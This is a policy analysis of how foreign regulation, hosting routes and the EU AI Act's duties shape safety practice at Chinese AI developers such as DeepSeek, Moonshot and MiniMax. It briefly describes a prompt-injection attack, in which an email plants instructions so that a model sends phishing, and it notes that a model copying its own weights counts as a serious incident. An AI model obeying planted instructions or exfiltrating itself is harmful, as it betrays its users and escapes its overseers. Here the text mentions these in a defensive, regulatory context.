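# Foreign market access and regulation as a driver of Chinese AI safety practice

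## How Chinese AI models reach foreign users, and what counts as safety practice

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most widely used AI models, and many of their users are outside China. Foreign governments regulate that use through privacy law, consumer law and, in the European Union, a law on AI models themselves. Foreign cloud companies and business customers can add their own requirements. How a model reaches foreign users partly determines whether these rules and requirements change how Chinese developers test, document and safeguard their models, because a rule affects a company only if the regulator can enforce it against that company and the company has something to lose.

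The foreign market for Chinese AI models is large. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens US firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use many companies' models through one interface, and tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

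### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release capable models for anyone to download, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Seven developers matter most for the question of foreign rules:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous with its R1 model in January 2025.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
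- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3 of July 2026.
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has listed its shares in Hong Kong.
- MiniMax is a smaller startup, also listed in Hong Kong.
- ByteDance makes Doubao, which had about 213 million monthly users in March 2026 and led the ranking of assistants in AppInChina's *China LLM Index* (2026).
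- Tencent runs the second-ranked assistant, Yuanbao, and makes the Hy3 model, which the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), placed second by usage on OpenRouter in August 2026.

These companies differ in how much they depend on foreign markets. MiniMax earned 70% of its $79 million revenue in 2025 overseas (Fortune, 2026). ByteDance and Alibaba lead the Chinese market (Caixin Global, 2025), so they could lose access to a foreign country with less damage.

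### The developer's own service

Chinese developers reach foreign users most directly through their own apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to the model. The user's text goes to servers the developer controls. DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy that its Hangzhou company is the data controller, the party legally responsible for personal data, and that it collects, processes and stores users' data in China.

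Other developers serve foreign users through a subsidiary outside China. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) names a Singapore company as the data controller, and Z.ai says it generally processes the data there. Tencent's *QClaw Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers an overseas AI agent, names the company's Singapore subsidiary, Tencent Cloud International, as controller. Alibaba Cloud lists contracting companies in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia for its Qwen service. A Singapore company gives customers and regulators someone to deal with outside mainland China, but it does not determine who within the group can see the data. Z.ai's terms, for example, also allow sharing with affiliated companies.

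When another business builds a product on the API, that business takes on some of the responsibility. DeepSeek tells such businesses that they are responsible for their own users' data, and Z.ai describes itself as a processor that acts on the customer's instructions.

On this route, only the developer can change the model. The developer can retrain the model, replace it or put a filter in front of it, for everyone or for one country. Moonshot AI already separates its users by territory. Its *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) cover mainland China, and users elsewhere get a different site and different terms.

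A foreign regulator can address the developer directly but may find no local office to hold accountable. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it. According to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), the authority rejected this because DeepSeek offered its service to Italian users, and it also found that the company had to appoint a representative in the EU. DeepSeek now names the firm Prighter as its representative for the EU and the UK. Regulators can also ask app stores to remove an app, but the stores may refuse. Berlin's data protection commissioner urged Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app, and both declined, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

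Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, also thinks that some European authorities chose the wrong legal ground when they objected that DeepSeek "transfers" personal data to China. The GDPR's chapter on transfers covers a company in Europe that sends data abroad, whereas DeepSeek collects data directly from the user's phone or browser. In his reading, DeepSeek therefore falls outside that chapter but must still meet the GDPR's duties on security, transparency and a legal basis for processing. Under those duties, a regulator can demand a lawful and secure service rather than safeguards for a data export.

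### A Western host

A host is a company, often a Western cloud provider, that runs a developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 on its Azure cloud in early 2025. Databricks, a US data company, sells Kimi models through its own service, under its own terms of use. The user's data goes to the host under the host's contract, and the Chinese developer need not see it.

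The host decides which version of the model to run and which filters to add, and it can train the model further where the licence allows. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make the host install it. A regulator in Europe or the United States can usually put pressure on the host easily, because the host has local offices and other business to protect. The host may then fix the problem itself and ask nothing of the developer.

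It was unclear from the start how far a ruling against a developer would bind the companies that host its models. In early 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *DeepSeek* that a European privacy restriction on DeepSeek would presumably also apply to Microsoft's version. That seems doubtful where the complaint is about data stored in China, since a host can store the data elsewhere.

Moonshot's licences have recently given it a stronger position on this route. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 required very large commercial users only to display the model's name. The K3 licence of July 2026 goes further and requires a large business that sells the model as a service to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, as the programmer Willison (2026) points out. The technology blog Interconnected gives the threshold as $20 million in yearly revenue, low enough to include almost every cloud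 platform that resells models. Moonshot therefore has income to lose if hosts turn away, and a host could ask for test results or security commitments when negotiating the agreement. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that requires no such negotiation.

### A free download

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which are the trained parameters that determine its output. Whoever runs the model holds the data it processes. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A developer that earns nothing from a user has little direct reason to meet that user's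 demands, although it may still care about its reputation and selling other services later.

One company's use of a Chinese model can involve both a free download and a hosting service. Airbnb, for example, told Fortune that it runs the Chinese models it uses through approved US-based service providers.

Anyone with the weights can change the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and acknowledged this only after users had noticed. The committees also estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. Christakis cites the security firm Protect AI, which found no vulnerabilities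 in DeepSeek's official R1 files but found modified versions that could run arbitrary code when loaded.

A regulator can enforce rules against the businesses that run a downloaded model if it knows who they are, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source records where open models end up. To regulate the developer, a regulator needs a rule that applies to the release itself, as some duties in the EU AI Act do. Even a cooperative developer cannot recall or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

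### Three layers of safety practice

Safety practice here means what a developer does to limit harm from its models, and it has three layers.

Disclosure is what the developer publishes about a model and its risks. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report to the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. Meinhardt and colleagues list reports with detailed benchmark scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but mention no safety section in either.

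Product measures are the warnings, filters and data handling around a model, such as DeepSeek's setting that lets users keep their conversations out of future training.

Model-level work covers risk evaluation, safety training and security. For example, if a model can read a user's email and send replies, an attacker may plant instructions in a message to make the model send phishing emails. Model-level work includes training the model to ignore such instructions and testing before release whether it does.

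Which safety measures reach users depends on how they access the model. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and builds its own interface loses the warnings in DeepSeek's app and any filter that runs on DeepSeek's servers, but trained behaviour stays in the weights until someone trains it out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still encountered political censorship when it ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, and concluded that the censorship was part of the model rather than a filter on the company's service. Safety training also stays in the weights. If a regulator gets a developer to make the warning in its app clearer, that helps the app's users but not people who use the model through another host or a download.

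Outsiders can check some layers more easily than others. Anyone can read a report or look for a warning on a screen, but they have to test the model, ideally against its predecessor, to find out whether safety training has improved.

### Conduct-based conditions and origin-based restrictions

A conduct-based condition grants or restores market access once a company changes what it does. For example, Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reports that new downloads of the DeepSeek app stopped in South Korea in February 2025, after the company acknowledged neglecting some of the country's privacy rules, and that the service returned at the end of April. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users about false answers, and closed the case in exchange for binding commitments from the company.

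An origin-based restriction excludes a product because of the country its developer answers to. The Dutch government barred civil servants from using the DeepSeek app, citing its policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme. DeepSeek cannot get that restriction lifted by improving its privacy policy or making its model safer. The House committees similarly object that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing".

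A condition penalizes a company for staying as it is. A restriction based on origin imposes the same loss whether or not the company improves, so it does not directly reward safer conduct.

Many decisions mix concerns about a company's origin with concerns about practices it can change. Taiwan barred government departments from using DeepSeek, calling it a security risk, and also raised concerns about censorship and data ending up in China. DeepSeek could in principle change how its model answers political questions and where it keeps foreign data, but it would still be subject to Chinese law. Device bans, which are government orders that keep an app off official devices or out of official work, are not always about origin. India's finance ministry, for example, told its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek. For each decision, it is useful to check whether the company could regain access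 by changing its practices.

### When a change counts as driven by foreign access

The causal question is whether wanting to reach foreign users leads Chinese developers to adopt safety practices they would not otherwise have adopted. A change counts as driven by foreign access if it followed a foreign demand, matches that demand, and would not have happened anyway because of Chinese law or the developer's own plans. The demand can come from a regulator, a host or a business customer.

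Timing is the easiest part to establish but the weakest evidence by itself, because these companies release models and rewrite their terms so often that some change will follow almost any demand. Checking whether the change matches the demand rules out some coincidences. For example, if a regulator asks for a warning about false answers and the company publishes new benchmark scores a week later, the company has not met the demand.

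It is hard to rule out causes other than foreign market access and regulation. Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) gives legal requirements as a reason for publishing registration details for the company's models and algorithms. China requires such filings in any case, so publishing the details need not reflect openness towards foreign users. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 appeared in a peer-reviewed paper, and a wish for scientific standing could explain it without any pressure from regulators.

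Some evidence can distinguish between these explanations. If a developer changes only the version it offers in the country that made the demand, Chinese law is an unlikely cause. The demand is a more likely cause if similar developers that didn't face it made no such change, or if the company itself gives it as the reason. These comparisons work best for privacy terms and app features, which can differ by country, and worst for model-level work, because a developer that releases the same weights worldwide has no separate domestic version to compare.

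## Theory: when access to a market raises a foreign company's standards

Social scientists studied how foreign rules change exporters' products long before AI, mainly in industries such as cars and chemicals. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade often leads countries to tighten their rules, although many people assumed that countries would loosen them to compete for business. When a large, rich market sets strict product rules, foreign companies have to meet them to keep selling there. Vogel called this the California effect. One of his examples was German carmakers, which had to meet California's strict environmental rules to sell cars there.

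The effect can spread from the company to its own government. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* that an exporter already meeting a stricter foreign standard may want the same standard at home, because it can then make one product for both markets while its domestic rivals have to catch up. German carmakers were already building cars to US exhaust limits in the 1980s, which strengthened Germany's push for stricter limits across the European Community. Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict exhaust limits tend to have stricter limits themselves.

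Other evidence is mixed. Several of the earlier studies that Perkins and Neumayer review found little or no link between trade and environmental rules. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume that grew out of Vogel's book, report some movement towards stricter standards but also lasting differences between countries.

Research on Chinese exporters is closer to the case of AI developers. Christmann and Taylor (2001), in *Globalization and the Environment*, surveyed firms in China and found that those with multinational customers or exports to developed countries did more to regulate their own environmental performance. Zeng and Eastin (2011), in *Greening China*, found that Chinese provinces had better environmental records when their main export markets and foreign investors came from countries with strict standards. It therefore matters which foreign markets a company sells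 to, as well as how much it sells abroad. Causation may partly run the other way, since cleaner firms probably find it easier to win Western customers.

Companies can also comply superficially. Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing number of studies in which voluntary environmental codes typically did little or nothing to improve the performance of the companies that joined. Firms in China that hold international management certificates adjust how fully they comply based on how closely their customers check and what penalties they expect.

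### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, made a similar argument about the European Union, whose rules on matters such as privacy and chemicals have changed business practice far beyond Europe. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

- Market size: the market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
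- Regulatory capacity: the government has institutions that can write and enforce rules.
- Strict rules: the government is willing to set stricter rules than others do.
- Targets that cannot move away: the rules protect consumers, who stay where they are, rather than governing capital, which can go elsewhere.
- Products that are costly to split by region: the company finds it better to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market.

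To explain why some companies follow EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe, Bradford relies most on how hard it is to keep separate standards for different markets. Doing so may be technically difficult, or it may mean losing the savings of large-scale production. Sometimes the law prevents it, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete country by country. Some companies could easily sell different versions of a product but keep one standard to protect their brand.

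Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to the draft EU AI Act. They divide the company's choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version everywhere. It does so when the following holds for its business outside the EU:

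*revenue from the compliant version − the running costs of EU compliance > revenue from a separate version − the costs of meeting local rules − the cost of maintaining two versions*

The cost of designing the compliant version does not appear because the company has already paid it in order to stay in the EU.

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of the Act to change products outside Europe. They thought this less likely for Chinese companies, because most of the dominant ones did not operate abroad and those that did, such as ByteDance with TikTok, tended to have separate foreign products already. Chinese developers now do much more business abroad, so the forecast for Chinese companies needs reassessing.

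### The size of the foreign market

Estimates of how much Chinese developers' models are used abroad vary widely because they measure different things. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked visits from 135 countries to the websites of large language models in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organisation RAND. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share of global visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months. The peak was brief, and by August 2025 US models had about 93% of nearly 8.2 billion monthly visits, leaving at most about 7% for Chinese models.

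Website visits miss much of the use of open-weight models because, as Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out, an organisation that downloads a model and runs it itself does not appear in the traffic data. Chinese developers do much better on downloads than on visits. Between August 2024 and August 2025, they accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and US developers for 15.8%, according to a Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*.

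Chinese open-weight models' share of use through OpenRouter has grown even faster, from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Despite that title, the figure covers only one marketplace, as does the 57% share among US firms in July 2026.

Revenue is a better measure of what a developer could lose. MiniMax earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, or 60.8% of its revenue, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). The share was about 72% a year earlier, based on figures in 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Foreign revenue more than tripled over the year, but its share fell because revenue in mainland China grew even faster.

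MiniMax's customers have changed too. Its founder said businesses accounted for about 80% of its annualised revenue in August 2026, up from about 30% a year before. Annualised revenue, which had passed $800 million, projects current sales over a full year, and Yicai cautions that it differs from booked revenue. Businesses can bargain over safety terms in a way that individual app users cannot. MiniMax also lost $358 million in the half-year, so it can hardly afford to give up most of its revenue and has little spare money for compliance.

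These figures meet Bradford's market-size condition only in part. MiniMax has more to lose abroad than ByteDance or Alibaba, but its foreign revenue figure covers everything outside mainland China, so it does not show how much MiniMax depends on the EU. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models gained most in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China. Chinese models passed a 20% share in 11 countries. If Zeng and Eastin's findings carry over to AI, growth in countries with light regulation gives developers little reason to raise their standards.

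### Enforcement, strictness and mobility

The EU can threaten large fines, but it needs a way to collect them. Siegmann and Anderljung use the GDPR as a precedent. Regulators issued about 91 fines in its first year and had issued 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. Enforcement was still slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The same law may be a weaker threat to a developer such as DeepSeek than to Amazon, Google and Facebook, which have offices and large revenues in Europe that a regulator can reach.

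The EU's rules also have to require something that a developer does not already do. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to regulate private AI companies strictly, perhaps more strictly than the EU in some areas, and noted that it had already adopted rules on recommendation algorithms. Access to Europe adds little where Chinese law requires the same thing as the EU, but it can make a difference where the EU requires something that Chinese law does not, such as a particular risk evaluation. The two sets of rules can also conflict. A developer could not use the same version of its service to meet both China's content rules and a foreign demand for uncensored political answers.

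European consumers will not move abroad to use a chatbot, so in that sense they are the kind of target Bradford describes. But they can easily switch to another model. According to Wang and Siler-Evans, Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-quarter as much as US rivals, which should help keep customers who pay by use. Most people use free versions and never notice the price difference. Developers can also launch elsewhere first or leave Europe out.

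Open-weight models meet this condition least well. Under world trade rules, a government can ban imports of cars that break its exhaust limits, and customs officers can stop the cars at the border. But a European business can download an open-weight model from a public website even if the developer has never opened an office or sold a subscription in Europe.

### One version or two

Whether a developer changes its product for everyone depends heavily on when in development it has to make the change. Siegmann and Anderljung call the point where two versions separate a fork. A late fork is cheap, as when Tesla limited Autopilot in Europe with a software update to meet European rules on driver assistance and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A chatbot developer can similarly identify most European users by their internet address and show them a notice that they are talking to an AI.

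Creating a separate version for one market costs much more if the versions split early in development. If a rule requires different training data or a model that is more robust to attack, the developer may have to retrain the model, and keeping a second version means paying for much of the work twice. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought that developers might improve general-purpose models worldwide if compliance required changes to the initial training. They expected a much smaller worldwide effect if developers could comply by fine-tuning (further training a finished model) or adding a filter.

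Chinese developers can already split a product into regional versions late in development, as Moonshot AI's separate terms for foreign users show. They can therefore easily limit warnings and data settings to one region.

Open-weight models are harder to vary by market. If a developer publishes a safer model for Europe and a less restricted one for everyone else, Europeans can download either. A rule on the model itself therefore pushes the developer to release one safer version worldwide, if the regulator can enforce the rule. If the regulator can't, the developer can publish the model unchanged, or forbid European use in the licence and do little to check compliance.

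Competition also affects the choice. A few dominant companies can more easily settle on the same standard, as Google, Facebook and others did when they applied the EU's code on hate speech worldwide. Chinese developers face many domestic rivals, and a developer that makes its model more expensive or restrictive for everyone risks losing users to them.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these conditions combine. Let *p* be the developer's chance of market access if it complies, *q* its chance if it does not, *V* the value of the market and *C* the cost of complying. The developer complies if

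*(p − q) × V > C*

The numbers below are invented. In every case the market is worth 100.

| Case | Chance with compliance (*p*) | Chance without (*q*) | Gain from complying | Cost (*C*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct-based condition | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | Complies |
| Origin-based ban | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | Does not comply |
| Freely downloaded weights | 1.0 | 0.95 | 5 | 20 | Does not comply |
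| Cheap fix for one region | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 5 | Complies in that region only |

Under the origin-based ban, the developer gains nothing by complying, even if the market were worth ten times as much. With freely downloaded weights, the developer can reach almost the whole market without complying. The table still values the market at 100 in this case, which overstates its worth to the developer because many users of downloaded models pay the developer nothing.

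A cheap regional fix makes compliance more likely but less useful to people elsewhere. Suppose market access is worth 30 to a developer, which can satisfy the regulator either by retraining its model for 20 or by adding a regional filter for 5. Retraining leaves a net gain of 10 and the filter leaves 25, so the developer chooses the filter. For the same reason, if the regulator cannot tell a real risk evaluation from a well-written report, the developer has an incentive to write the report without doing the evaluation.

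Weak enforcement, like free downloads, weakens the incentive to comply. If the developer's chance of access without complying rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the gain from complying falls to 15, which no longer covers the cost of 20. A fine that the regulator can collect would strengthen the incentive again.

The prospect of a ban can weaken the incentive to comply. If the developer expects a 50% chance that the government will exclude all Chinese models whether or not they comply, its expected gain from complying halves to 15, which is less than the cost, so it does not comply. In this example, it stops complying once it thinks the chance of a ban exceeds one in three. A narrower restriction weakens the incentive less. If the government closes only official use, worth 10 of the 100, the gain from complying is still 27, which exceeds the cost.

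The calculation leaves out reputation. Complying in Europe may help a developer win customers elsewhere who see it as a sign of quality, and a developer that expects this should be willing to pay more to comply.

### Governments that copy and companies that comply

Sceptics point out that few governments have copied the AI Act. After South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, the Washington think tank CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that both efforts had stalled. Peru had passed laws modelled on the EU's but lacked the oversight to make them work. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and several others preferred lighter approaches. CEPA blames the Act's complexity and the high cost of complying before a product goes on sale.

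A law that copies only part of the EU AI Act may require little of companies, as in South Korea. The Korean law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but does not require an outside audit before launch. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), which would hardly change MiniMax's calculation, whereas fines under the EU Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

Privacy law spread much more widely. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites research that found strong signs that Europe influenced privacy standards elsewhere, as governments tried to keep access to the EU market. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects to this influence because it pressures countries to adopt rules their own citizens had no say in.

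A company can follow EU rules worldwide even if no other government adopts them. Bradford treats companies following EU rules and governments copying them as separate effects, and argues companies can converge on one standard even while the great powers disagree. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study of popular websites in which 58% offered US users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires in Europe. CEPA accepts that something similar could happen with AI if a few large companies find it cheaper to build everything to EU specifications.

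The sceptics' evidence therefore leaves open whether Chinese developers will change their models. It does make worldwide compliance less likely, because each government that adopts the same rule enlarges the market for a compliant model and makes a separate, non-compliant version less worthwhile. Companies that already comply could lobby other governments to adopt the rule, as happened in Europe partly because of German carmakers' exports. However, Siegmann and Anderljung say that researchers have demonstrated this route for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

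China could also copy the EU's rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to do this than the United States, since Chinese lawmakers had already drawn on EU rules for data protection and chemicals. EU standards would then apply even to developers with no foreign customers, but the pressure to comply would come from Chinese regulators rather than from a wish to sell abroad.

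## What the EU AI Act requires of a Chinese model developer

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its requirements for a Chinese developer depend mainly on how much computing power went into training the model and whether the model is released under an open-source licence. The developer of a smaller open-source model has to write a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the training exceeds a computing threshold, the developer also has to test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

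The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The leading Chinese language models used far more than that. The provider is whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. If a Chinese developer uploads its weights to a public repository that Europeans can use, the developer is the provider, not the repository.

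The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the four basic duties:

- Technical documentation: the provider records how it trained and tested the model, with the results of its evaluations, and gives this to the AI Office on request.
- Information for other businesses: the provider explains the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their products.
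- Copyright policy: the provider sets out how it complies with EU copyright law, including how it detects and respects rights holders' refusals to have their work used.
- Training summary: the provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

These duties mostly concern disclosure. A provider has to document its test results, but Article 53 does not set a safety level the model must reach.

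Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the representative checks that the provider has prepared the required paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

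A developer that runs its own chatbot in Europe must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and AI-generated images, video and audio must carry machine-readable marks (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). These product requirements come from Article 50 of the Act and still apply under an open-source licence.

### What an open-source licence removes

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary because, as the European Commission points out, open weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. It must also cooperate with the Commission.

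The Act therefore requires no risk evaluation or safety training for an open model below the systemic-risk threshold. Most of the Chinese models that European businesses have downloaded are probably in this group.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence may require users to credit the developer and may include proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on especially dangerous uses. It must not limit use to research, require very large users to get an extra licence or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

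DeepSeek's MIT licence for R1 meets these conditions, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 probably does too. The Kimi K3 licence appears to fail because it requires large businesses that resell the model to sign a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot more revenue to protect. If the licence does fail, Moonshot would have to provide the full documentation for K3 and appoint a representative in the EU, even if K3 were below the systemic-risk threshold.

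Under the guidelines, a developer can sell optional services alongside a free open model without losing the exemption, so DeepSeek can charge for its API while giving the weights away. A developer that offers a model only through its own paid service gets no exemption.

Systemic-risk models never qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever their licence. The exemption exists because an open release promotes research and already provides much of the transparency that the required documents would. But publishing weights does not show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, and the developer cannot recall the copies if this ability is discovered after release.

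### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects many notifications before training ends. Article 55 then adds four duties, which Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* lists:

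- Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, release or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The evaluation must follow standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under the guidelines, serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. The duties continue after release, for the model's whole life.

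A provider whose model has passed the threshold can still argue that it is not dangerous enough to be in this class. The provider must prove that the model does not match the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It cannot cite safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. A Chinese developer whose model is some months behind the best American ones could argue that its model is less advanced, though this would be hard to reconcile with advertising that the model rivals them.

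### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify which risks a developer should test for or how much security is enough. The General-purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers. The transparency chapter supplies a standard documentation form, and the copyright chapter commits signatories to measures such as following websites' instructions to web crawlers and naming a contact for complaints.

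The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. A signatory writes a framework that sets out in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory assesses at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It runs its own tests and normally brings in independent evaluators too, and it sends the AI Office a report on the model at release. The first report on a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

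Under Commitment 8 of the code, a provider also has to name who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The provider has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Under the code's security measures, a signatory that releases open weights has to protect them from theft only until it publishes them, since anyone can download them after that. Evaluation before release matters more for these developers than for a company that keeps its weights private, because that company can still change its model or switch it off later.

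The Article 55 duties apply whether or not a provider signs the voluntary code. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, for example with an analysis of how its measures differ from the code's. Under the guidelines, it may get more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can expect simpler supervision, and the Commission may reduce a fine if the company has carried out its commitments.

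Signing the code does not guarantee that the Commission will accept a provider's compliance measures. Only official European technical standards would create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timetable updated that month. Signing the code also does not commit a company to the separate transparency code, which covers labels on AI-generated content.

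### Which Chinese models pass the threshold

The threshold measures computing, which depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. For many language models, a good approximation is:

*operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two calculations per token that each parameter takes when the model processes text, plus about four more when training adjusts the model. Most large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters.

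DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24*

That is about a third of the threshold. The European Commission's formula refers to total parameters because it is given for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The Commission's more general rule is to count the calculations actually performed, which for a mixture-of-experts model means using the active parameters. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters would give an estimate of about 6 × 10^25, roughly 18 times too high.

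A second method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the time used, their top speed and the share of that speed achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. If the chips ran at half the top speed the guidelines assume for a similar Nvidia chip, the total is about 5 × 10^24 operations, also below the threshold.

The same formula gives the following estimates for later models, using figures their developers have published.

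| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
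| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4 × 10^24 |

The figure for Kimi K2.5 includes the training of Kimi K2, on which Moonshot built it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is too close to the threshold to establish whether the model exceeds it. The table covers only the main training run, but the Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30%, so a developer could estimate 9.4 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25. A model with 50 billion active parameters would pass the threshold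 at about 33 trillion training tokens, so models larger than V4-Pro will probably exceed it.

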